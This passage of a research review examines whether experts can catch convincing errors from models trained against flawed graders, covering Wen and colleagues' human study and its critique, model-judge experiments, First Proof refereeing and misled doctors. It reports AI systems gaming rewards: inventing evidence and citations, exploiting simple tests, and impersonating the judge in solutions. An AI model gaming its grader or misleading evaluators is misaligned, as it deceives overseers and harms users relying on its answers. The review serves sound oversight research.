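| Credits a criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a warning about pregnant women and people with weak immunity; the answer mentions only pregnant women | Probably, when the rubric is long |
| Credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the child should stay home; the answer says only to stay home | Probably, and knowledge may make it worse |
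| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for isolation until every blister has crusted; the answer suggests limiting contact for a while | Less often, within the expert's own field |

Noticing that a criterion is only partly met takes more patience than knowledge. A doctor with twelve compound criteria to check may see the warning about pregnancy, recognize the right subject and move on without checking the rest of the criterion. Splitting the criterion in two would make both the doctor and the grader less likely to make this mistake.

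An expert might even find it harder than a beginner to notice what an answer leaves out. A doctor who knows that chickenpox remains contagious until the blisters crust over may read that reason into advice that omits it. A parent who doesn't know this would be more likely to notice that the advice comes without an explanation. The omission matters here because the parent asked the question and, unlike another doctor, could not fill in the reason.

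Specialists should do best at catching loose matches, because their training largely consists of learning to tell similar things apart. An infectious disease doctor would be unlikely to mistake "limit contact for a while" for a clear isolation rule. This advantage shrinks when the question is from a neighboring specialty, where the expert recognizes the terms but doesn't know every distinction.

The mix of mistakes was nearly the same throughout training, in medicine and science, and for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from rubric grading itself rather than from one model's blind spots. If so, people who grade by rubric might be prone to them too. But both graders are language models from the same company, so their similarity is weak evidence about doctors.

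All three types also concern content that an answer omits or states too loosely. They do not cover confident false claims that no criterion mentions. Expert re-grading should add the most with these claims, because an expert who reads the whole answer can catch them, while a rubric does not direct a grader to check them.

### What grading conditions leave hidden

Experts may miss errors they could recognize because they lack the time or tools to check. Kirchner and colleagues' participants had no calculator or scratch paper, and their instructions warned that they might not have time to read everything. The mistake in the paint problem takes seconds to find with a calculator, but 3.25 looks plausible to someone who has only 45 seconds to read. A result obtained this way may be much more informative about experts who have many outputs to grade than about experts with plenty of time.

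Longer answers make the problem worse. If an expert spends ten minutes on every answer, and answers grow as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the expert has almost two thirds less time for each line. The trained policy's answers also contained more factual claims, and more incorrect ones, so the expert would have more to check in the same ten minutes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as reasoning grows longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors in tasks near the limit of expert ability.

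The rubric can narrow an expert's attention as well. Developers may want experts to use the same rubric as the grader so that the two sets of verdicts are easy to compare. But the panel's reversal suggests that an expert who marks only the listed criteria might likewise approve a long answer with several new false claims. Asking experts for an overall judgment before showing them the rubric would give them a chance to object to anything it omits.

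Finally, experts often see one answer at a time. Wang, Hao and colleagues note that a single response may look fluent even when a comparison of early and late checkpoints reveals the exploit. A closing sentence that assures a patient that the advice covers every important risk might seem harmless in one answer. If it appears in 2 out of 100 answers at the first checkpoint and 80 out of 100 at the last, it deserves investigation, but an expert who reads only the newest answers cannot see the change.

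## The experiment in which human error rose after training, and the dispute over it

Much of the worry about misled experts rests on one experiment with people. Wen and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning and paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training. These judges accepted far more of the wrong outputs from after the training, although they did not know which model had written them. In December 2025, Chandna and colleagues posted a critique of the code behind the training, and in 2026 they presented it at ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They argue that the training was too unusual, and probably too faulty, to show what normal training does, but they do not contest the human judgments.

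### Two tasks with known answers

The experiment needed tasks that people find hard to judge but whose correct answers were already known. For reading, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words). Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept two of the four choices, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to pick one and argue for it.

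For programming, they used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems. The policy wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

The researchers started with Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both small by current standards. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the models to imitate 531 answers with arguments and 2,148 correct programs. The "before" outputs came from the resulting models.

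### Three training rewards

The researchers trained the reading policy twice, with different rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Many developers use Chatbot Arena's data, so the general reward is arguably more typical.

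For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated their evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators relied heavily on simple tests they wrote themselves, averaging 2.4 per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, meaning those the untrained model's programs passed most often, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

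That close match makes the programming result less surprising than it first appears. The policy learned to pass a couple of simple tests, and the people who then judged its programs relied largely on the same kind of check. Normally we wouldn't know whether people miss the same errors as the grader, but here the researchers chose a grader that would. The design is a fair imitation of a grader fitted to human habits, but it is weaker evidence about a grader that follows a rubric written for another purpose.

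### How people judged the outputs

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 35 after a practice round of ten arguments each. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model. Most of the 35 described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people and kept ten, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. They dropped people who submitted verdicts in the style of ChatGPT or wrote careless tests. This selection should have left evaluators who were harder to mislead than the original group.

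A reading evaluator had three minutes for each output, with the passage on the same screen. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words, so evaluators could look things up but not read the whole passage. A programming evaluator had ten minutes and could run the program on any input.

The researchers assigned outputs at random, hid which model had written each one, and never gave anyone the same question twice. For each reward, they drew 250 questions. In 200 of these, the models from before and after training were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. In the other 50, only one was right. They then reweighted the verdicts to reflect how often each case actually occurred. They calculated false positive rates only from questions that both models got wrong, so each rate is based on roughly 100 questions.

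Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. An "unsure" verdict of 50% therefore counted as a rejection. In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and any other $1.50. The programming payments depended on confidence as well:

| Verdict on a program | Paid if right | Paid if wrong |
|---|---|---|
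| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as real probabilities. Developers who use experts to check a grader would usually want those experts to report doubt, since it is a reason to look at an output again.

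### How much the errors increased

Human approval rose with all three rewards, while correctness barely improved:

| Training reward | False positive rate | Overall error rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

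The two reading runs began with the same model. Their starting rates probably differ because each run had its own set of questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Wen and colleagues say in the published abstract that the false positive rate increased "by 24.1%" on the reading task and "by 18.3%" on programming. These figures are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming, so evaluators accepted wrong answers 59% more often and wrong programs 62% more often.

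Although correctness hardly changed, it is possible to estimate which mistakes drove the overall error rate. An additional wrong output that people accept raises both approval and error by the same amount. An additional correct output that they reject raises error but lowers approval. If correctness stayed exactly flat:

rise in wrong acceptances = (rise in error + rise in approval) / 2

rise in wrong rejections = (rise in error − rise in approval) / 2

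For programming, error rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, so practically all the new mistakes came from people accepting wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, error rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0. About 10.8 points of that increase in error would then come from people accepting wrong answers, and 4.8 points from people rejecting correct ones. Evaluators in that run seem to have become worse at judging the arguments in general, as well as more trusting of bad ones.

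The reading evaluators were also not very accurate to begin with. Before training, they gave the wrong verdict 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, so three minutes with the passage had helped them little. Their performance is some evidence of how people judge work they cannot properly check, but it is a poor guide to how a specialist with a reasonable amount of time would do.

### What had changed in the outputs

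Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written explanations for their verdicts to find out why they had accepted the trained model's outputs. On the reading task, both the trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. When asked about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

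Some of the evidence was real but misleading. One question asked what the Belphins, who govern Earth in one of the stories, are. The right answer was robots, but both the untrained and the trained model chose an alien race and quoted parts of the story. The evaluator of the untrained model's argument noticed that the quotation did not rule out robots. The evaluator of the trained model's argument thought that its quotations provided the evidence needed. Looking up a quotation would expose an invented one, but these were real, so an evaluator had to understand the story well enough to see that they proved something else.

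The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model sometimes argued for one choice and then chose the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After training, the policy more often stayed with one answer, and its faulty reasoning about causes became subtler.

The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's passed 34.2% of the dataset's tests and the policy's passed 44.7%. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test. The policy's program passed that test and two more, and the evaluator accepted it.

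The policy's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more branching, so people often had to resort to testing, the part of their work that the reward had imitated. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. It could equally have learned to handle only simple inputs, and an evaluator who tries only those would see the same results either way.

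### Effort, individual evaluators and a control

Reduced effort does not explain the rise in evaluators' errors. In the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy's programs and 540 on the untrained model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained policy's programs. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, so we cannot tell from the times whether the trained policy's arguments needed longer to check.

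Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones did not cause the result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. A statistical test of the average rise gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, which is about as much as one can expect from ten people.

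The most informative control replaced the flawed rewards with rewards for true correctness. The researchers rewarded the reading policy only for choosing the right answer and the programming policy only for passing all the tests in the dataset, then had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, human approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. If any reinforcement learning made outputs this misleading, this training should have done so too, so the flaws in the original rewards look like the cause.

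The reading half of this control is weaker than the programming half. Rewarding the model for choosing the right letter does not improve its arguments, which were so unconvincing that evaluators often answered "unsure". The researchers counted those answers as rejections, so the low false positive rate partly reflects poor writing. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

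### The probe that failed

Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their trained policy, modified from one that had worked on a model with a planted trigger. The original probe needed only two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it is not. Subtracting the model's internal activity on one text from its activity on the other gives a direction. The probe scores a new program by how far the model's activity on that program lies along this direction.

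Wen and colleagues replaced this simple subtraction with a small neural network and searched over training settings and layers of the model. They reported their best score, which was not much better than guessing. Reporting the best of many attempts normally makes a method look better than it is, so the failure is fairly convincing for this kind of probe. The result does not show that the policy was hiding anything, because it may have misunderstood the problems.

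### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend the paper to feedback from AI systems, and began by rerunning the reading experiment with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But about 98% of the trained policy's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues had published as the starting point already answered B 88.5% of the time, and they had not known this.

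A policy that nearly always answers B can hardly be using the story, so Chandna and colleagues checked what text it received. The training code cut every story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the cut and full versions, and it rated 88.6% of the cut stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking enough information to answer the question. These ratings seem reliable enough for the purpose, since GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 could accept only 4,096 tokens, but the code cut the stories far more than that limit required.

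The reward models received only the question, the two choices, and the policy's answer and argument. Without the story, they could not detect an invented quotation. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories, so it could only learn which arguments tend to look correct.

The two omissions left the policy with little else to learn. It could not work out the right answer to most questions, and a right answer would have earned no more reward than a wrong one with an equally good argument. Chandna and colleagues consider both omissions serious bugs that developers of a real system would try to remove, and they say the paper never mentions them. An appendix table does omit the story from its list of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but only a very attentive reader would notice what that implies.

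The code for the programming task had milder faults. It cut the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. This limit might have encouraged denser programs, which people find harder to read, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the rise in human error on the task.

### Rerunning the reading task with the story restored

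Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment that used the general reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, so that they could give the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the prompts to mark for the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word.

| Run | Policy saw | Reward model saw | Accuracy |
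|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | first 482 tokens | no story | about 52% → 50% |
| Repaired, Llama 3.1 | whole story | whole story | 49% → 72% |
| Cuts restored, Llama 3.1 | shortened story | no story | little better than guessing |

In the repaired run, reward and accuracy rose together. (The published training curve starts lower, at 36%, but ends at about the same level.) When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, training made the policy more accurate.

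The last row shows an ablation, in which the researchers put some of the original faults back to see which ones mattered. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected of a policy without the story, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues write that the original reward hacking came entirely from the two missing-story problems. The ablation does not support that, because both problems were present again and accuracy did not fall as it had before. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed, but the researchers did not test these separately.

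One possible explanation is that the ablation kept the marks on quotations, as its description suggests. The reward model could then still penalize invented quotations without having seen the story, which would remove one of the tricks that had worked on the original evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues were worried about a different problem. In their human study, correctness was practically flat, but people accepted more of the wrong answers. Accuracy was practically flat in the ablation too, and the reward apparently still rose, so the policy may have become more convincing without becoming more correct. Only human evaluators could have determined whether this happened.

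Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They reran only one of the three setups, citing a tight computing budget, since each run with full stories took about three days on eight specialized processors. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problems, which seems likely because it had even less access to the stories. They also accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on feedback from their users. But they doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is in standard training.

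### The reply

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from the original team. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a system built with a particular flaw so that researchers can study its effects. They say the reward models' weaknesses were deliberate but the effect on people was not. Nobody prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that if an exploitable reward made the resulting behavior intentional, hardly any reward hacking would count as unintended.

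They also defend the setup as realistic. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that the largest laboratories can probably afford long inputs but many other companies may not be able to. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They accept that intention comes in degrees and that people may draw the line in different places.

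The point about intention is reasonable, but it does not answer the main objection. Wen and colleagues say that the effect emerges from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrast their work with an earlier experiment in which other researchers designed the rewards to be exploited. A model organism with deliberate flaws is much closer to that earlier experiment. Truncation may well be common, but few developers would knowingly train a model on a set of questions if truncation had removed the information needed to answer nearly nine in ten of them.

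The comparison with hurried people is more interesting but also incomplete. The reply cites earlier debate experiments in which the judges had not read the passage either, but as Chandna and colleagues point out, those judges had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations. The reward models in this experiment had neither.

### What remains of the result

None of these faults affects what happened in the human study. The evaluators had the full passage or the full problem, the correct answers came from other people or from tests, and nobody knew which model had written an output. Even if the training was strange, the evaluators accepted the trained model's wrong outputs more often than the untrained model's wrong outputs on the same questions. After this experiment, one can no longer argue as a general rule that anything a policy learns from exploiting an automatic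 grader would look silly to a person.

It is unclear how often ordinary training has this effect. The reading task now offers very little evidence, because the policy could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The programming task offers stronger evidence. Two thirds of its problem descriptions were intact, it was possible to pass all the tests, and the same policy improved in the control, where the reward was accurate. But nobody in this dispute repaired and reran the programming half, and its reward was unusually close to the evaluators' own method of checking.

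The faults may be more relevant to developers than either side suggests. Grading code can accidentally drop part of the input, and experienced researchers failed to notice that their model answered B almost nine times out of ten. A few seconds spent counting the answers would reveal this pattern, but reading individual arguments would not.

### Graders without the source and experts who do not open it

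The reply raises the broader question of whether a grader that never receives the source is a good stand-in for an expert who could open it but doesn't. Suppose an AI model recommends a drug dose and cites a clinical guideline. Neither a grader that sees only the answer nor a pharmacist who reads it without opening the guideline can tell whether the guideline contains that dose. Both would accept an invented recommendation if it resembled what guidelines usually contain.

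The pharmacist still has two advantages. First, an expert remembers many correct doses and would reject an absurd one without looking it up. Such knowledge is almost no help with the questions in QuALITY, because nobody knows what a Belphin is until they have read the story. Second, an expert can become suspicious. A pharmacist who opens one guideline in ten, choosing the doubtful cases, will sometimes expose an invented source. The grader never will, so a policy that trains against it is not penalized for inventing sources.

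In practice, though, the grader supplies the reward, not the expert, and it will keep rewarding invented sources until someone notices and corrects it. The expert, who checks only occasionally, then has to catch invented sources from a policy that has already been trained for hundreds of steps to sound well sourced. The human study gives some reason for concern. Evaluators on its reading task had the source on screen and three minutes to use it, but they still accepted about two thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers.

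None of the three reading runs paired a policy that can read its sources with a grader that cannot. That case matters most here because developers are more likely to face it. In the original run and the ablation, neither the policy nor the reward model had the full text of the story, and in the repaired run both did. A policy that can read its sources could earn reward by being right, because true claims with real quotations also sound plausible. Whether it would do so or start making things up probably depends on which is easier, and the published runs did not test this.

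### Later experiments with model judges

Some newer experiments test whether training goes wrong when the judge sees the whole question. They use language models in place of people, so they provide evidence about the effect of training, which is the disputed half of the result, but not about human error.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard competition-style math, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge saw the full problem and the trained model's visible solution, but no answer key, and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative about which answers were right. A judge weaker than the model it grades can therefore be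 enough to cause this kind of failure, even without missing information.

However, the policy's methods were mostly crude. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A mathematician would presumably find it odd for a solution to include a statement that it had been accepted, so an expert re-grader should catch the kinds of grading failures seen in this run.

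The errors in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) are less conspicuous. Small Qwen models answered school math problems, judged their own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones they had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and cleanly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. Models from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the Qwen models were trained than before.

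Zhou's control, much like the true-correctness control in the human study, rewarded answers that matched the key and kept everything else the same. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. So in both experiments the inflated approval came from the flawed reward, not from training itself.

The result also supports the main suspicion of Chandna and colleagues. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap can be written as:

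pass rate − accuracy = (share of answers wrong × false positive rate) − (share correct × share of those rejected)

The gap between judge approval and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so it stays small when a policy is usually right. When Zhou allowed a model to reason, it answered 84% of problems correctly even before this training, and the gap afterwards was about 9 percentage points instead of 74. The original reading policy was right about half the time and could rarely do better, so the gap had much more room to grow. Even under those conditions, the failure is not certain. In five runs with a Gemma model, judge approval became inflated in three and stayed normal in two.

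For programming, the closest parallel is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning with test suites that let some wrong programs through. In 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so GRPO gave all the group's positive advantage to wrong programs. But nine of the eleven kinds of wrong output were at least as common among the untrained model's passing but wrong programs as among the trained model's. The paper concludes that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones, at least over the period measured.

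The same may have happened with the APPS programs. The untrained model probably already wrote some programs that handled simple inputs and failed on harder ones, and a reward based on two simple tests would favor those programs. The policy would not need to represent an evaluator or a way to fool one. This would make the result easier to believe under ordinary training, because weak tests are common and selection requires no special skill from the model. The problem would also be easier to anticipate. Before training, developers could collect the untrained model's wrong programs that pass the reward's tests and check how many of them experts accept.

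## Whether real expertise protects against convincing errors

The people who accepted so many wrong outputs in Wen and colleagues' experiment were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had only a few minutes for each output. Developers who re-grade medical advice or mathematical proofs would hire people who know the subject far better, and might give them more time. If those experts catch the errors that convinced the participants, re-grading is safer than the experiment suggests.

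No published study appears to have compared specialists with non-specialists on outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. But there is good evidence on how specialists cope with convincing errors in general, mostly from mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs and doctors who received wrong advice from AI.

### What specialists look for

A careful outsider can check whether the numbers add up and whether a quotation is real. A specialist also knows which part of the task should be difficult and what a good answer needs to cover. If a proof gets through the hardest step in two lines, a mathematician in that field will check those lines closely, even if they read well. A pediatrician will recognize that advice about a feverish baby is bad if it ignores the baby's age, even if every sentence in it is true, because fever in a newborn can be an emergency.

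*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much expert knowledge can matter. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with typical rubrics, then scored it on two sets of criteria for the same questions. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria written by practicing doctors and not used in training.

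The doctors' criteria focused on whether an answer got the main decision right for that person. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

A language model applied all these criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether a doctor grading a queue of answers would have noticed the same faults. Other models' preferences are an uncertain guide to what a doctor would notice. The researchers also had two models compare answers from before and after training without a rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model's answers. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in about 90% of pairs and the other in about 1%, and only scientists could say which judge was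 right.

### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

The most thorough recent test of specialists comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions the mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten problems between May 28 and June 1, 2026. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three came from university teams, whose software calls public models repeatedly and has them check one another's work. One answer was lost to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

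The organizers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from lists that the problems' authors had suggested. Two or three of them graded each solution over two days at Harvard, without knowing which system had written it. They could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then settled on one verdict per solution:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
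|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Correct apart from faults that are easy to fix | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The organizers separated minor from major revisions by asking whether a referee would trust another specialist to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct proof with terrible citations still passed.

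The referees worked in far better conditions than most re-graders. Each had two days to judge three or four solutions, or about half a day for each, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three or ten minutes. The authors had also supplied their own proofs, which another specialist had already checked. The referees' reports compare several AI solutions with these proofs, which made some mistakes easy to see. On two problems, for example, one system tried to prove the opposite of the correct result.

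### What the referees caught

The referees repeatedly described solutions that worked through routine steps in minute detail and hurried over the hardest one. All of them rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence in algebra). The solution was clear and readable, but it spent a long time on easy material and gave the crucial step one vague paragraph. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments and cited several important books that had nothing to do with the claim.

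The referees knew that the missing step was the problem. A reader who judged that solution by its share of correct lines would have given it a high mark, and a grader whose rubric rewards each completed step might have done the same.

The referees also recognized implausibly strong claims. In a probability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a lemma, an intermediate result, that it attributed to earlier work, but the sources did not contain it. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version would amount to an unproved conjecture. Another system used a similar lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. An outsider could have checked the sources and found that the lemma was missing, but would probably not have known that it was an open problem.

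Citations were a weakness throughout. Referees found missing or faulty references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions, although its prompt had asked for careful citations. In the worst case, on a geometry problem, it cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove. The paper contained no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. The Princeton team's system invented a definition and supported it with a paper older than the general concept.

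One mistake was much less obvious. The problem was to decide whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof cited a result as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for "almost every" one, in the technical sense that exceptions can exist but are negligible in total. This was the key point according to the solution itself, so the false citation hid the central difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". All three referees rejected the proof.

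### How far the result reaches

This is strong evidence that specialists can catch errors that other readers would miss, but the test was easier than the number of rejected proofs suggests. At least five of the 22 failed solutions included an admission that the proof was incomplete, so rejecting them took no expertise. Several others were hard to mistake for good work, including one with two false inequalities on its first page.

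No one can calculate the referees' false positive rate from these results, because their verdicts became the official ones. Only an independent check, such as a machine-checked proof, would reveal an error that every referee of a passing solution had missed. Such an error is plausible. One referee called a passing solution to a problem about lattices essentially flawless on a technical level, but warned that its arguments were difficult to check line by line.

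The organizers tested only finished systems, so the results can't show how training affected the proofs. A model might learn to write out easy steps at length because a grader rewarded visible detail, but students who cannot solve a problem do much the same thing without being trained against a grader. To tell whether training was responsible, the referees would have needed wrong proofs of the same theorems from an earlier checkpoint.

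Using experts to protect against convincing errors takes a lot of their time. Abouzaid told Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, that a main finding was how hard the solutions are to check. In one case, the referees spent a lot of time on a claim that a system had wrongly described as a known fact. They decided that it was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, so even the two days at Harvard were rushed by mathematicians' standards. Few developers could afford half a day of a specialist's time for every output they re-grade.

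### The proof that OpenAI withdrew

The first batch of First Proof problems, in February 2026, shows how specialists perform with less structure. The organizers published ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. They did not supervise the attempts or formally grade the answers.

OpenAI used a model that was still in training, with feedback from mathematicians. On the day the official solutions came out, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues thought six of their ten proofs were probably correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more. The company had initially believed its proof for the second problem was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians'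 analysis.

Scientific American describes most of the outside submissions as very convincing nonsense, and reports that experts began to question several credible-looking proofs almost as soon as the official solutions appeared. Specialists did find the errors, but it helped that they had a correct proof for comparison and many colleagues looking at the same time, neither of which is available to a re-grader working alone on a new question.

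The way OpenAI chose its proofs may also have contributed. For some problems, the company submitted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. Suppose an expert accepts 10% of wrong proofs and reads three wrong attempts at the same problem. If the expert's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one looks correct is:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The expert judges proofs as well as before, but choosing the most convincing attempt favors errors the expert tends to miss, much as training does with a grader. OpenAI does not report whether it chose the withdrawn proof this way.

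The episode resembles on-policy validation in one respect, since researchers kept trying newer versions of the model as training went on. The researcher James Lee recalled that the model could solve two of the problems at first and, by the team's estimate, at least three more later. The withdrawn proof shows that experts can be too confident about a current model's work. But OpenAI published no comparison of the wrong proofs from each stage, so the episode is not evidence that training made the model's errors harder to see.

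### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors who consult an AI system usually want help with a case, whereas referees set out to find mistakes. Several experiments have measured what happens when the AI's help is wrong.

The most detailed study is by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 doctors who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They marked whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer.

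The system helped on the whole. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 correct ones spoiled. The cases that matter most here are the 48 in which a doctor was right at first and the system was wrong:

| Did the doctor think a cited passage supported the system's wrong answer? | Doctors who kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| No | 23 of 25 (92%) |
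| Yes | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Fifteen times, one of these doctors gave up a correct answer after reading a passage that seemed to support a wrong one. The passages were real, and the doctors had them on screen with the relevant sentences highlighted. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. Genuine quotations misled some of Wen and colleagues' readers in a similar way.

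There were only 48 cases, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed well supported. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have read the passages more generously. The ratings would then partly reflect the decision instead of causing it. Whatever the reason, the doctors still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers.

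The conditions were also very different from those at Harvard. The whole session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question, and the researchers asked the doctors not to look anything up. But the doctors had given their own answer before they saw the system's. An expert re-grader who reads the output first has no answer of their own to defend and might be persuaded more easily.

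Randomized trials also show that flawed AI advice can mislead doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes one in which 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions that some of the doctors received. Those doctors did significantly worse, even though everyone in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

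The damage looks smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment in which experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a judgment that had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold. The share must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the advice wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Good advice corrected an expert's mistake less often, in 29 assessments.

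All four experiments show that experts can make mistakes and professional knowledge does not guarantee that someone will reject a wrong answer. The dermatologists had already shown that they knew the correct answer in all 48 cases. Researchers did not compare a model's errors before and after training in any of the experiments, and they wrote the errors themselves in the ChatGPT trial.

### The testers who thought something was off

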